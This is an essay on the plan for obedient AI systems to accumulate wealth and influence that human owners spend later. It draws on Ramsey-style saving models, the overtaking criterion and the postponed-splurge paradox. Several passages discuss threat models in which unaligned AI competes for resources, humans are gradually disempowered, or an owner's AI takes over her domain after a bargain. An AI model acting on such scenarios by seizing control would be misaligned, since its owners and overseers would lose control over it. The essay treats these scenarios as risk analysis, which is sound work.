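# Telling AI to accumulate now and spend later: whether the spending ever comes

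## The plan to let AI accumulate now and let humans spend later

Many researchers who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence expect AI systems to take over most economic work, and to do it faster than people can supervise. One proposal for keeping people in charge of such an economy is for human owners to tell obedient AI systems to build up money, property and political influence now, and to hand these over later, once the owners have worked out what they want. The proposal addresses the fear that people who stop to think will lose ground to competitors who do not, but it does much less to ensure that the owners ever spend what has been accumulated.

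### One owner and one instruction

Suppose a woman of fifty has $1 million and an AI system that will manage it as she asks. She does not need the money and has not decided how to use it. She might pay for medical research or buy land for a nature reserve. So she tells the system to grow the money and keep it under her control until she or her daughter wants it. The system trades, founds companies, buys machines and covers its running costs from the proceeds, and she looks at the accounts once a year.

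She is the system's principal, meaning the person or body whose instructions an agent carries out. She is also the owner, because the assets are hers. Her order is a deferral instruction, which tells the system to accumulate resources now so that the owner, or someone the owner names, can use them later. If she had asked only for growth, with no date, condition or purpose for spending, her order would have been a growth mandate. The two are easy to confuse because the system would do the same things under either on almost any given day. Permanent deferral is the outcome in which the resources are never used for the purposes she had in mind. This can happen without any theft or loss, even if the fortune has kept growing.

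If she takes nothing out, each year's gains earn gains of their own, so a sum W with a yearly return r compounds to W(1 + r)^t after t years. At 5 percent above inflation, her $1 million becomes about $11.5 million in fifty years. Some forecasters think AI could bring explosive growth, many times faster than today's. At a return of 30 percent, the same $1 million becomes about $498 billion. She would then be a hundred years old, and waiting one more year would add another $149 billion, more than the entire fortune had been worth five years before. This growth makes the plan attractive, but it also makes the reason to keep waiting look about as strong in year fifty as it did in year one.

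This plan assumes that the AI system obeys. The usual meaning of obedience here comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whose *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) calls an AI system aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Researchers now often call this property intent alignment. It concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability, so a system that buys its operator apples because it mistakenly believes the operator likes apples best is still aligned.

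The definition offers the woman with the fortune some protection. An aligned system would also try to find out what she wants when it is unsure, weighing the importance of the decision against the nuisance of asking, so it would probably check occasionally whether she still wanted to wait. If she answers "not yet" every time, the system has done its job. Christiano deliberately separated the problem of getting an AI system to try to do the right thing from the problem of working out which thing is right, so it is still up to her to decide what the money is for.

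### Where the plan comes from

The best-known statement of the idea of gathering first and deciding later is Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). It concerns competition with unaligned AI systems, which would seek resources for their own ends. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to shape the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a matching strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources and power that people can decide how to use later, so they need not settle what they want before they start competing. In the comments, Christiano gave "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" as an example of an order a user might issue. Christiano offered the assumption as a premise for arguments about AI design and discussed ways it could fail. The commenter Wei Dai pointed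 out that the claim that humans can capture influence is separate from the claim that they will get a good result from it.

In the 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a plainer picture in which everyone has an AI assistant that makes money and fights wars, then comes back with the resources and leaves its owner to do "nice things" with them. This picture separates the labour, the values that direct the labour, and the things those values are about. When a parent hires a security guard, for example, the guard supplies the labour, the parent's care directs it, and the children are what the parent cares about. Carlsmith thinks human labour will be hopelessly uncompetitive after advanced AI, but that human values might still compete if AI systems did the work. Carlsmith also called the vision alien and flawed in many ways, but worth examining.

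A later version of the plan separates deliberation from competition. Deliberation covers how people work out what they want, including learning, arguing and settling their differences. Competition covers making money, campaigning, advertising and war. Two rivals could call a truce while they deliberate, but it would have to halt economic growth as well as fighting, since growth on one side would give it an advantage afterwards. Under the plan, both sides' AI systems instead keep competing at full speed while their owners deliberate in safety, and the owners direct the accumulated power once they finish. People have always been able to postpone reflection until after a struggle, but the struggle tends to change them. The hope is that owners who never had to fight won't be changed in this way.

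Supporters of the separation concede that it is imperfect. Each side has a motive to manipulate the other while they talk. It may also become clear who will win the competition before the owners agree on anything, and the richer side then has little reason to accept terms it would have welcomed when the outcome was unknown. Shielding owners from competition creates a further problem for spending. Ordinary competition tends to take wealth from people who don't think about what they do with it, but if AI systems shield owners completely, a person who never thinks seriously about what a fortune is for can keep it growing for as long as the systems do their work.

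People dispute whether owners can protect their values from competition. The dispute starts from the claim that competition shapes values, because agents who like work and rivalry will tend to gain resources faster than agents who like leisure. In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025, Beren Millidge traced a strong form of this worry to Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch". AI systems can copy themselves very quickly, so their numbers may grow until competition leaves no spare resources and values that don't help them compete disappear.

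The answer is that far-sighted agents can anticipate this, act just as the ruthless competitor would, and spend the winnings on their own values afterwards, which is strategy-stealing again. The rejoinder is that it assumes agents can keep their future selves and successors faithful without putting themselves at a disadvantage. Checking a successor's values takes effort, and a cautious agent will turn down some promising designs because it cannot check them. A rival that is content for any successor to hold power, whatever its values, avoids that effort. Carlsmith lists this advantage among the ways strategy-stealing could fail.

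The rejoinder seems right, but how much it matters depends on the size of the cost, and nobody has a good estimate of that. The cost may be trivial for one owner and one AI system over twenty years, but it could be decisive for a long chain of redesigned systems. Both sides also assume that the far-sighted agent will spend if it survives with its values intact. Yet an agent could keep its values and still judge, every year, that another year of growth would serve them better.

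### Whether obedience keeps the owner in charge

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known argument that aligning each AI system separately is not enough. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today because people steer these systems on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because the systems cannot run without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of gross domestic product, and pay for labour has made up around 60 percent for over a century.

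If AI systems replace the workers, most people lose the wages that gave them influence as customers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to heed its citizens, much as governments funded by oil revenue do now. People also can't count on the state or public opinion to correct the economy, because companies that gain from the change can use their money to influence both. Society can move away from what people want even if each AI system follows its own instructions.

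Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a harsher result. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich in absolute terms, perhaps through capital or state payments, but AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions and most activity comes to serve ends that matter to no human. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because other uses of land and energy drive up prices. The milder result is the harder one for the deferral plan to address, since an owner could have an enormous balance but very little say in economic decisions. The paper cites a precedent from Millidge, who argued earlier that the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs despite entering the industrial revolution in a strong position.

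Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI strategy, found the economic part of this unconvincing. Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if human labour loses its value, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earned wages, those wages would fall towards running costs, because making more systems is easy, and governments could tax what remained. Davidson also sees no competitive pressure for AI systems to own capital themselves, since an owner can let them make as much money as possible with no oversight, without losing any speed.

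The reply is strongest on the most powerful people. Davidson says a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies, and finds it hard to see how they would lose power if AI obeys them. Truthful AI advisers would warn them of the danger, and a group that small should be able to strike a deal. At worst, they could shelter in a bunker while their AI systems fought each other, then take control of the resources. Davidson accepts that nearly everyone else might lose power to this small group. Davidson thinks all humans could still lose power even if alignment is solved, but considers this about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

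Two of the paper's co-authors answered in the comments. One argued that formal title can outlast real control, and gave His Majesty's Revenue and Customs as an example. In the thirteenth century the king had a large say in customs revenue and could use it, but today he has almost none. Another commenter objected that English kings lost their powers through rebellion and the threat of it, as when Charles I was executed and James II was overthrown, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss of control. That is a fair correction to the history, but it does not refute the narrower point that a fortune can stay in someone's name long after that person has stopped directing it. The other co-author described a bargain that owners might knowingly accept, in which they enjoy wealth and power for a hundred years and their AI then takes over their domain and does as it pleases. The more people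 accept such terms, the harder it becomes for patient owners to keep up.

Davidson argues persuasively that nobody has yet explained in concrete detail how the head of a leading AI company would lose control of obedient, truthful AI. But the bunker is the purest form of the deferral plan, and the argument for it shows at most that the owner *could* spend later. Davidson also suggests a law that would require ordinary citizens to invest a state grant and let them draw only the income each year. This would give them something to live on but leave the capital unspent indefinitely.

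The wider debate over gradual disempowerment remains open. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in two accounts of it, including that of Kulveit and colleagues. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts survivors as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and will never have a realistic way to regain it. By that test, the woman with $498 billion is clearly not permanently disempowered if she can still call the money in tomorrow. She could keep complete control of the money and still never spend it.

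### Where the plan can fail

The owner may set no stopping date, in which case the argument for waiting one more year applies again every year. Rivals who reinvest everything may force her to do the same, possibly forever. She may never have meant to spend, because she wanted the growth itself or the status that came with it. She may die or become unable to order the spending, while the system keeps following her last instruction, to accumulate. Over a long wait, her aims or the system's may drift until the spending no longer serves her original purpose. Her heirs may not care about that purpose, and may keep accumulating out of habit or spend the money on something she would have disliked.

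Private trusts, charitable endowments and state investment funds are evidence on these points because they were also set up to accumulate wealth on someone's behalf. But humans managed them, they earned ordinary rates of return, and laws sometimes restricted what they could do, so any lesson for AI has to allow for those differences.

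## How much a patient owner saves when returns are very high

In a model economists have had for almost a century, a higher return often leads a patient person to spend a larger share of wealth now, even though the owner of a fortune growing by 30 percent a year can always find a reason to wait another year. The outcome depends on how much the owner discounts the future and how quickly the benefit of extra spending shrinks as spending rises.

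### Ramsey's problem

The model comes from Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who asked how much of its income a nation should save. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), he imagined a community that lives forever and wants as much total enjoyment as possible over all future years. More capital brings more enjoyment, but only up to a ceiling, which Ramsey called Bliss. The community has to save enough to approach Bliss eventually, but the faster it saves, the less it enjoys on the way.

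The economist John Maynard Keynes gave Ramsey a short way to work out how much to save. Suppose the community saves £z a year, and one year it spends an extra pound. It then reaches every later stage of its progress 1/z of a year late, so it loses 1/z of a year of the difference between Bliss and its present enjoyment. Under the best plan, the enjoyment from the extra pound exactly equals that loss. So the amount saved each year, times the enjoyment from an extra pound of spending, equals the difference between Bliss and present enjoyment. The interest rate does not appear in this rule, and Ramsey concluded that the right amount to save out of a given income is the same at any positive rate.

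A patient owner saves a large amount when returns are very high. In Ramsey's made-up example, a family living on £200 a year has 3 units of enjoyment, and Bliss is 8 units. A family with an income of £500 should then live on £200 and save £300. An extra pound of spending at that level is worth about one-sixtieth of a unit, and 300 times one-sixtieth equals the 5 units between the family's enjoyment and Bliss. Ramsey admitted that nobody would normally suggest saving so much.

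Ramsey's model recommends so much saving partly because he refused to count later enjoyment for less than earlier enjoyment. He called such discounting "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on "the weakness of the imagination". He may have meant this only for public policy, since he had apparently discounted the future in an earlier after-dinner talk to the Apostles, a private Cambridge society. Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, finds it convincing that the talk gave a personal discount rate and Ramsey's paper a public one. The owner of a private fortune could also discount the future in personal decisions while rejecting discounting in public policy.

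### The rule for one owner

The same reasoning works for the woman with $1 million, given two facts about her preferences. Her time preference, δ, is the yearly rate at which she discounts future wellbeing merely because it is later. At a δ of 0.7 percent, wellbeing a century from now counts for about half as much as wellbeing today. The curvature of her utility, η, is how fast extra consumption loses value as she consumes more. If her consumption doubles, one more dollar is worth half as much to her when η = 1 and a quarter as much when η = 2, so a high η means she is soon satisfied. Consumption includes anything she wants the money for, such as medical research or a nature reserve. Her yearly return after inflation is r.

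Start with two neighbouring years. If she puts off spending a dollar, she has 1 + r dollars next year. Each of those is worth less to her, by δ because it comes later and by ηg because her consumption will have grown at the rate g in the meantime. If the return is larger than these two losses together, she gains by waiting, and if it is smaller, she gains by spending sooner. Under the best plan neither change helps her, so r = δ + ηg, and her consumption grows each year at the rate

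g = (r − δ)/η.

This settles how fast her spending grows but not where it starts. Let x be the share of her wealth that she consumes each year, so that her wealth grows at r − x. If consumption grew faster than wealth forever, the money would run out. If wealth grew faster than consumption forever, part of the fortune would never pay for anything. The two must therefore grow at the same rate, so r − x = (r − δ)/η, and

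x = (δ + (η − 1)r)/η.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) derives an equivalent result for a whole economy and points out that comparing neighbouring years is not enough by itself. A plan can pass that test and still leave money unspent forever. With r = 5 percent, δ = 0 and η = 2, x is 2.5 percent, so she should spend $25,000 in the first year and 2.5 percent more each year after that. If she starts with $12,500 instead and raises it by the same 2.5 percent a year, every pair of neighbouring years still passes, because her consumption grows at the right rate. But $500,000 is enough to fund that spending forever. The other $500,000 grows to about $5.7 million in fifty years and never buys anything. If her AI system only asked her whether a dollar would do more good this year or next, neither of them would notice the mistake.

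### What a higher return does

When δ = 0 in the formula, she saves a fraction 1/η of her investment income whatever the return, as Ramsey also found. At η = 2 she saves half and spends half, so she spends 2.5 percent of her wealth at a 5 percent return and 25 percent at a 50 percent return.

A higher return makes her richer, which is a reason to spend more today, but it also makes waiting more rewarding, which is a reason to spend less. *Consumption Under Perfect Foresight and CRRA Utility*, a set of teaching notes from Johns Hopkins University, gives the share of her wealth she consumes each year as roughly r − (r − δ)/η. The first r is the gain in income, and the term after the minus sign contains the reward for waiting. As the return rises, the share rises if η is above 1 and falls if η is below 1. At η = 1 the two effects cancel, so an owner with δ = 1 percent consumes 1 percent of her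 wealth a year whether it earns 5 percent or 50.

The formula also shows when she spends the money. If we count each dollar of future spending as the amount she had to set aside for it at the start, she has spent half of the original fortune after about 0.69/x years.

| δ | η | Share consumed each year, r = 5% | Share consumed each year, r = 50% | Years to spend half, r = 5% | Years to spend half, r = 50% |
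|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.5% | 25% | 28 | 2.8 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.7% | 16.7% | 42 | 4.2 |
| 3% | 1 | 3% | 3% | 23 | 23 |
| 1% | 1 | 1% | 1% | 69 | 69 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 693 | 693 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.6% | no best plan | 125 | no best plan |
| 0 | 1 | no best plan | no best plan | no best plan | no best plan |

The fortune can keep growing despite this spending. With yearly returns of 30 percent, an owner with δ = 0 and η = 2 would spend about $123,000 of her $1 million in the first year. Fifty years later she would be spending about $87 million a year from a fortune of about $706 million. If she had spent nothing, she would have had $498 billion, but she would have lived worse by her own standards. This example assumes that returns arrive once a year, while the formula treats them as arriving continuously. Yearly returns make the shares lower, 18 percent instead of 25 in the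 top row.

In the bottom row the formula gives a share of zero, and with δ = 0 and η below 1 it gives a negative share. No best plan exists in either case, because whatever she intends to spend, she could do better by spending less at first and more later. In general, a best plan requires the growth she wants in her consumption, (r − δ)/η, to be lower than r. With δ = 1 percent and η = 0.9, this holds only when the return is below 10 percent.

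High returns lead to permanent deferral only when the owner has little time preference and is also slow to be satisfied. For such an owner, each rise in the return makes the problem worse. An owner with η above 1 does eventually spend, and does so sooner when returns are high.

All of this assumes an owner who plans forever, either because she cares about her heirs as much as herself or because she does not expect to die. An owner with a final date eventually spends everything she does not plan to leave to heirs, though she may spend most of it very late. Ramsey found that a person with a long but limited life, who wants to leave a fixed sum to heirs, saves at first and later does what his paper calls "splashing". With thirty years left, δ = 0 and η = 1, the woman should spend one-thirtieth of her wealth in the first year, one twenty-ninth of what remains in the second, and everything by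 the end. If η were 0.5 and the return 30 percent, she would spend about $37 of her $1 million in the first year and keep more than three-quarters of the fortune, at its present value, for the last five years.

### How soon people have enough

Much depends on whether η is above or below 1. Governments need a value for it too, because they use Ramsey's equation to compare the costs of public projects now with their benefits later. The UK Government's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* gives the existing British values as 0.5 percent for δ, 1 for η and 2 percent for expected growth in consumption per person. According to CETEx's *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book* (2026), the official rate includes another 1 percent for the risk of catastrophe. A yearly chance that nobody will be left to enjoy the money has exactly the same effect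 in the formula as impatience, so an owner who rejects impatience on principle but sees a 1 percent yearly risk of losing everything should plan as if δ were 1 percent.

Groom and Maddison's *New estimates of the elasticity of marginal utility for the UK* estimated η in four ways, from income tax schedules, changes in consumption over time, how people divide their spending among goods, and the insurance they buy. The central estimate was 1.5, with a confidence interval that excluded the official value of 1. With δ at 1.5 percent, including the catastrophe risk, an owner earning an ordinary return of 5 percent would consume 1.5 percent of her wealth a year if η = 1 and 2.7 percent if η = 1.5. At a return of 50 percent, the shares are 1.5 percent and 17.7 percent. The choice between the two values of η matters fairly little for road building, but it could decide whether an owner with very high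 returns spends half of her fortune in four years or in forty-six.

Time preference is even less settled, since it is partly a moral question. *Discounting Disentangled*, by Drupp and colleagues, surveyed more than 200 experts on it. Their most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5 percent and the mean was 1.1 percent, according to the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018). No best plan exists if time preference is zero, η is 1, as the British government assumes, and the risk of catastrophe is left out. *Reverse engineering the philanthropic discount rate* tried to work out investors' time preference from past market returns, but concluded that the other quantities in the calculation were too uncertain.

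Climate economists have faced the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the values that three of them chose to a simple economy with a 5 percent return. William Cline's values (η = 1.5, δ = 0) imply saving 67 percent of income, William Nordhaus's (η = 1, δ = 3 percent) imply 40 percent, and Nicholas Stern's (η = 1, δ = 0.1 percent) imply 98 percent, however poor the country is to begin with. The entry calls the last figure outlandish and concludes that nobody should choose a δ close to zero without first checking how it would affect people living now. That seems right for a private owner too, and the check is easy. If her answers imply that her family should spend half of the fortune over the next 693 years, she may want to reconsider them.

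None of these estimates deserves much trust at extreme wealth. The British evidence comes from taxpayers and households, none of whom had $498 billion. The formula also assumes that η stays the same as wealth grows, which simplifies the mathematics but has little evidence to support it at that scale. Acland and Greenberg, in *Elasticity of Marginal Utility of Income for Distributional Weighting and Social Discounting*, note that governments need the same number to weigh gains to poor people against gains to rich people. A value good enough for comparing a nurse with a banker may be a very poor guide to how much a trillionaire would benefit from another billion dollars.

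New products could keep η low. In a June 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, suggested that a Mongolian of the distant past might have expected richer descendants to tire of yogurt, yurts and horses and to spend their money on singers. Instead people invented other things to buy. Ramsey had recognized in 1928 that inventions create new wants, which is a reason to save, but he thought they also make income easier to earn later, which is a reason not to.

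The purpose of the money matters even more. Trammell pointed out that a classical utilitarian might use great wealth to create new happy beings, each adding as much to the world's total welfare as the one before. For such an owner, each extra dollar spent does almost as much good as the one before, so η is close to zero. Classical utilitarians also tend to agree with Ramsey that later wellbeing should count as much as present wellbeing. They therefore come closer than almost anyone to meeting both conditions for deferring forever, even though they value the money only for the good it can do.

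### What the very rich do

*A Theory of Saving under Risk Preference Dynamics* (Ma, Song and Toda, 2026) cites research showing that the richest 1 percent of American households raised their saving rate from about 43 percent of disposable income in the 1980s to over 54 percent. A rate that high does not by itself suggest that they will put off spending forever. If all their income came from investments and δ were zero, a saving rate of 54 percent would fit an η of about 1.9, and people with that η spend plenty. It is harder to explain why the saving rate rises with wealth. The formula gives the same rate at every level of wealth, and the usual models of uncertain income, in which returns have settled down and tastes are fixed, predict that the very richest run down their wealth.

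Ma and colleagues explain the pattern by letting tastes change. In their model η also measures how much a person dislikes risk, and it can change from year to year. When consumption is very large, an extra dollar is worth far more to someone with a lower η, and the gap widens without limit as wealth grows. Even a small chance of a lower η next year then justifies saving nearly everything. As wealth rises towards infinity, the share of it consumed falls to zero and the saving rate approaches 100 percent. This result does not require risky returns, uncertain income or unusual patience.

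The result fits the woman with the fortune, who is waiting because she has not decided what she wants. She may later find a cause that could absorb any amount of money, so by this argument it is reasonable for her to hold back almost everything in the meantime, and more so the richer she gets. In the model, this motive for waiting disappears once her η has fallen as low as it can go. If she were very rich and certain that her η was about to rise, she should spend nearly all her wealth at once. But she could keep waiting indefinitely if she always thinks a still more absorbing cause could turn up. The size of this effect at real fortunes is less clear than the result at infinite wealth, and owners may also save for motives that the model leaves out, including a liking for wealth itself.

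The question matters most for the people who will end up with most of the money. Ramsey closed the 1928 paper with a society in which families discount the future at different rates. Those whose rate is below the interest rate save until they reach Bliss, and the others sink to bare subsistence. Trammell similarly argued that someone who never tires of what capital can buy will save more and should eventually own most of the wealth. Because saving moves wealth towards people unlike the average, even a perfect estimate of the average person's η could be a poor guide to how the largest fortunes get used.

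### Returns that keep rising

The rule so far assumes a constant return, but some models of advanced AI predict that growth will keep speeding up. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) call growth explosive when world output in a single year is at least 30 percent above its previous record. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth this century at about even.

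In Erdil and Besiroglu's main argument, output depends on technology and on capital, which includes AI workers once AI can do human jobs. People can use output to build more AI workers, which both produce goods and do research. Suppose that 1 percent more capital raises output by β percent. Using an estimate that 1 percent more research effort eventually raises American productivity by about 0.32 percent, they find that growth accelerates whenever β is above 0.68. Each round of investment then raises output by proportionally more than the round before. Before AI, the supply of human workers prevented this, because people could not use output to build more of them.

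A second argument, from Erdil and Besiroglu, does not require technological progress to accelerate. If an AI system that replaces a worker costs about $15,000, a figure they derive from computing prices and a guess at the brain's processing power, the economy can grow by more than 30 percent a year as long as people save about 20 percent of income, which is an ordinary rate. A population of owners with δ = 0 and η = 2 would save half of their investment income, well over what the model requires, while their consumption grew rapidly. Very fast growth therefore does not depend on owners who refuse to spend. However, Erdil and Besiroglu treat the saving rate as fixed. They say only that AI could raise it, by making investment more productive and concentrating wealth among keen savers, or lower it, because people who expect to be rich want to spend some of that wealth early.

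Ramsey's equation shows when people would do that. It still holds year by year if the return changes, so consumption grows slowly while returns are low and quickly once they rise. The starting level then depends on everything the owner expects. Suppose the woman has δ = 0 and η = 2 and expects to earn 5 percent for ten years and 50 percent forever after. At a constant 5 percent, she would consume 2.5 percent of her wealth a year. If she expects the boom, she should consume about 8.4 percent now, or $84,000 of her $1 million, which is more than the money earns. She will be so rich later that saving a dollar today is a poor use of it. With η = 1, the forecast would not change her present spending, and with η below 1, she would spend less now.

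An owner who expects an AI boom is therefore probably wrong to spend nothing until it arrives, unless she is very hard to satisfy or has a purpose that will still be short of money after the boom.

Returns are unlikely to rise forever. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect growth after full automation to approach the pace at which computing power accumulates, historically 20 to 30 percent a year. They rule out infinite output in finite time as physically impossible, and they note that energy, electricity grids or cooling could hold growth below that pace. They mainly ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner should accept in exchange for such growth. The answer also depends on whether there is a limit to how good life can get at any moment. If there is, the planner should give up a great deal to avoid the risk and might prefer not to build the technology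 at all. If there isn't, the prospect of enormous wealth can outweigh the risk. In the formula here, wellbeing has such a limit only when η is above 1.

### Returns in robots and returns in ballet tickets

These figures for r all assume that the price of investment goods relative to consumption goods stays the same. In the interview with Patel, Trammell argued that this might not hold in an AI economy. If each robot can build enough others that there are 100 by next year, the return measured in robots is about 10,000 percent. But robots would also become cheap while the number of ballerinas stayed the same, so the return measured in ballet performances would be lower.

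Suppose one robot trades for 100 ballet tickets today and for 1.05 tickets next year. An owner who invests one robot ends the year with 100 robots, which buy 105 tickets. She has earned about 10,000 percent in robots but 5 percent in ballet tickets. If she wants ballet, the r in the formula should be 5 percent, and the return in robots is irrelevant to how long she should wait.

Something like this has already happened in computing. Trammell described Moore's law, the long fall in the cost of computation, as the value of computation halving every eighteen months because people keep running out of uses for it. But Patel noted that renting an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more in 2026 than three years earlier, because better AI models had made each chip more useful. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, objected more generally that people may not tire of extra robots if they are new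 kinds that do new things. Robots would then keep more of their value, and returns, measured in things people want, would stay high.

The same owner can therefore have reason to wait longer for some goals than for others. If AI makes medical research cheap, the woman's money will buy far more of it after the boom, which is a reason to hold some back, though a weaker one if other people will have paid for most of the research by then. The supply of land for a nature reserve won't grow in the same way. If the price of land rises as fast as her fortune, her return measured in hectares is zero, and with any time preference she should buy more land now than later.

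## When no date is the best date to start spending

Some owners have no best plan. The consumption formula gave this result for an owner with no time preference and an η of 1 or less. Economists and philosophers have found the same problem in other settings, including one with low returns and a limit to how much anyone can enjoy. In each setting, every spending date is worse than some later one, so an owner who always prefers the better of two dates never spends anything.

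### The postponed splurge

In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* (1965), the economist Koopmans looked for the best rate of saving in an economy that lasts forever and has a growing population. Like Ramsey, he did not want to count people's wellbeing for less because they live later. If the planner adds up the average person's enjoyment in each year, a best path exists, and it leads to the golden rule, the highest consumption per person that the economy can keep up forever. But this sum gives a year with two billion people no more weight than a year with one billion, so each person in the crowded year counts half as much. Koopmans proved that if the planner instead weighs everyone equally, by multiplying each year's average enjoyment by the number of people alive, no best path exists.

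Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, sets out the assumptions behind the proof. Time never ends, and the planner does not discount the future. The population grows by the same percentage every year. Each person's enjoyment rises with consumption, but each increase adds less than the last. Capital can partly replace labour, and doubling both doubles output.

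At the golden rule, the return on extra capital equals the population growth rate. Suppose both are 1 percent a year, and each of a million people gives up $100. After seventy years, the $100 million has grown to about $200 million and the population to two million, so each person can have $100. After another seventy years, four million people can each have $100. Waiting always raises the total benefit because more people can receive the same amount, so the planner never hands the money out. Koopmans later called this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

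Koopmans concluded that if the population grows forever, a planner cannot give equal weight to everyone who will ever live. The planner has to discount the future or give each person less weight when the population is larger. He thought it might shock other economists that an endless future puts "mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought". The problem comes from the endless growth, since Ramsey had found a solution for a population of constant size, which also adds up to infinitely many people over time.

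The return in this example is only 1 percent, and Shiell's version of the proof assumes a limit on how much any one person can enjoy, so permanent deferral doesn't require explosive growth or insatiable owners. A donor who wants to help as many people as possible, in a population that keeps growing, could put off spending forever even with the money in a savings account.

### How to compare plans that never end

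Without discounting, the total enjoyment from an endless plan is usually infinite, and so is the total from most of its rivals. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed a way round this in 1965, the overtaking criterion, which compares running totals instead. Write U(a_t) for the enjoyment that plan A gives in year t and U(b_t) for the enjoyment from plan B. Plan A overtakes plan B if

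lim inf (T → ∞) of Σ [U(a_t) − U(b_t)], summed from t = 0 to T, is greater than 0.

Plan A is better than plan B if there is some year after which A's running total stays ahead of B's by at least some fixed amount. Suppose B gives 2 units of enjoyment every year, while A gives nothing for ten years and 3 units a year from then on. Both totals are infinite over endless time. After thirty years each plan has given 60 units, and from the next year on A is always ahead by at least 1 unit, so A is better.

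The criterion cannot rank two plans if each keeps overtaking the other. This matters little when the planner counts only the average person, because Koopmans showed that any plan that cannot be ranked is then infinitely worse than any plan that can.

If an owner intends to spend a growing fund all at once, spending it in year eleven achieves more than spending it in year ten, year twelve achieves more than year eleven, and so on without end. But delaying forever means never spending the fund, which achieves nothing and is worse than spending it on any date.

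This makes a common shortcut unsafe. Economists often solve a problem for a fixed number of years and then let that number grow. Cai and Nitta, in *Treating the Future Equally*, prove that under two conditions the resulting plan is the best one by the overtaking criterion. Their economy has a ceiling on the capital it can sustain, and its population does not grow. The shortcut fails for the owner with δ = 0 and η = 1, whose fund can grow without limit. She should spend one-thirtieth of her wealth this year if she has thirty years left, and one-thousandth if she has a thousand. As the number of years grows, her spending in any given year approaches zero.

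### The wine and the charitable trust

Philosophers have posed even simpler versions of the problem. In 1983 John Pollock asked when to drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which never goes bad and improves forever. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints the passage. *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?* (Landesman, 1995) asks the same question about money held for charity. An altruist who wants the best result faces an endless series of better options and no best one.

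In the 2017 forum post *The Philanthropist's Paradox*, a donor who does not discount the future leaves money in a trust and tells the executors to keep investing it until it will do as much good as possible. This looks like a deferral instruction because it includes a purpose and a condition for spending, but the executors can never meet the condition, so in practice they are carrying out a growth mandate.

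The post describes a further problem for what philosophers call presentists, who care only about people alive when they make a decision. A presentist in 2017 could let the money double by 2067 and then spend it on people who were alive in 2017. But by 2067 many new people will have been born who also count, and the same reasoning favours waiting until 2117. The money ends up going to people who did not matter at all by the original donor's standards. A donor who counts later people equally would at least consider the final gift enormously valuable, however late it came. The presentist can foresee that the result will be worthless by their own standards and still reach it through steps that each seem reasonable.

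One commenter did not see a paradox. Waiting lets the money grow, but the world also gets richer, so each dollar does less good. The commenter thought both the money and the cost of doing good grow at roughly the rate of economic growth, and saw no reason to expect the money to grow faster for most of history. This is a fair point about actual donors, but the puzzle remains for anyone whose money does grow faster.

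### Why the lack of a best date is no reason to wait forever

Wanting the best result doesn't commit someone to waiting forever. Leaving the wine in the cellar forever is worse than drinking it tonight. Because no date is best, a person who tries to choose the best one will fail whatever she does, so this aim gives her no more reason to wait forever than to stop in year forty. If she picks a date from the whole list at the start, a later one would have been better, but she will still get to drink some very good wine.

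If she decides one year at a time, she never drinks the wine. Each year she compares drinking it now with drinking it next year, and next year is better. But she assumes that she would drink it next year, and she won't, because she will make the same comparison again. An AI system follows the same procedure if it asks its owner every January whether another year of growth would serve her aims.

Predicting her own behaviour does not solve her problem, because no prediction stays true once she acts on it. If she expects never to drink the wine later, she should drink it tonight. But next year she would be in the same position and could reason the same way, so she should expect to drink it then, which is a reason to wait tonight. She needs a rule that she does not reconsider every year.

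### The case for patient philanthropy

Patient philanthropy is the proposal that donors invest for decades or centuries before they give. It resembles the paradox, but its main advocate, Philip Trammell, expects the waiting to end. He explained his case at length in the interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to…* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020).

The argument starts from other people's impatience. Suppose investments return 6 percent a year, and people are getting richer, so that producing the same amount of wellbeing costs 4 percent more each year. Investors accept this because they discount their own future wellbeing by the remaining 2 percent a year. A donor who does not discount can do about 2 percent more good for each year they wait. After a century, each original dollar does about seven times as much good.

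Trammell pushed this to an extreme case in which global poverty has disappeared and the only people left to help are typical investors in rich countries. After 279 years of growth at 2 percent, they are 250 times richer than such investors are today. Over that time, money growing at 4.4 percent would have multiplied 165,000 times. Trammell calculated that giving it to these investors would create slightly more wellbeing than giving the original sum to the world's poorest people now. This assumes that extra consumption never stops adding to wellbeing and that a unit of wellbeing matters equally whoever gets it.

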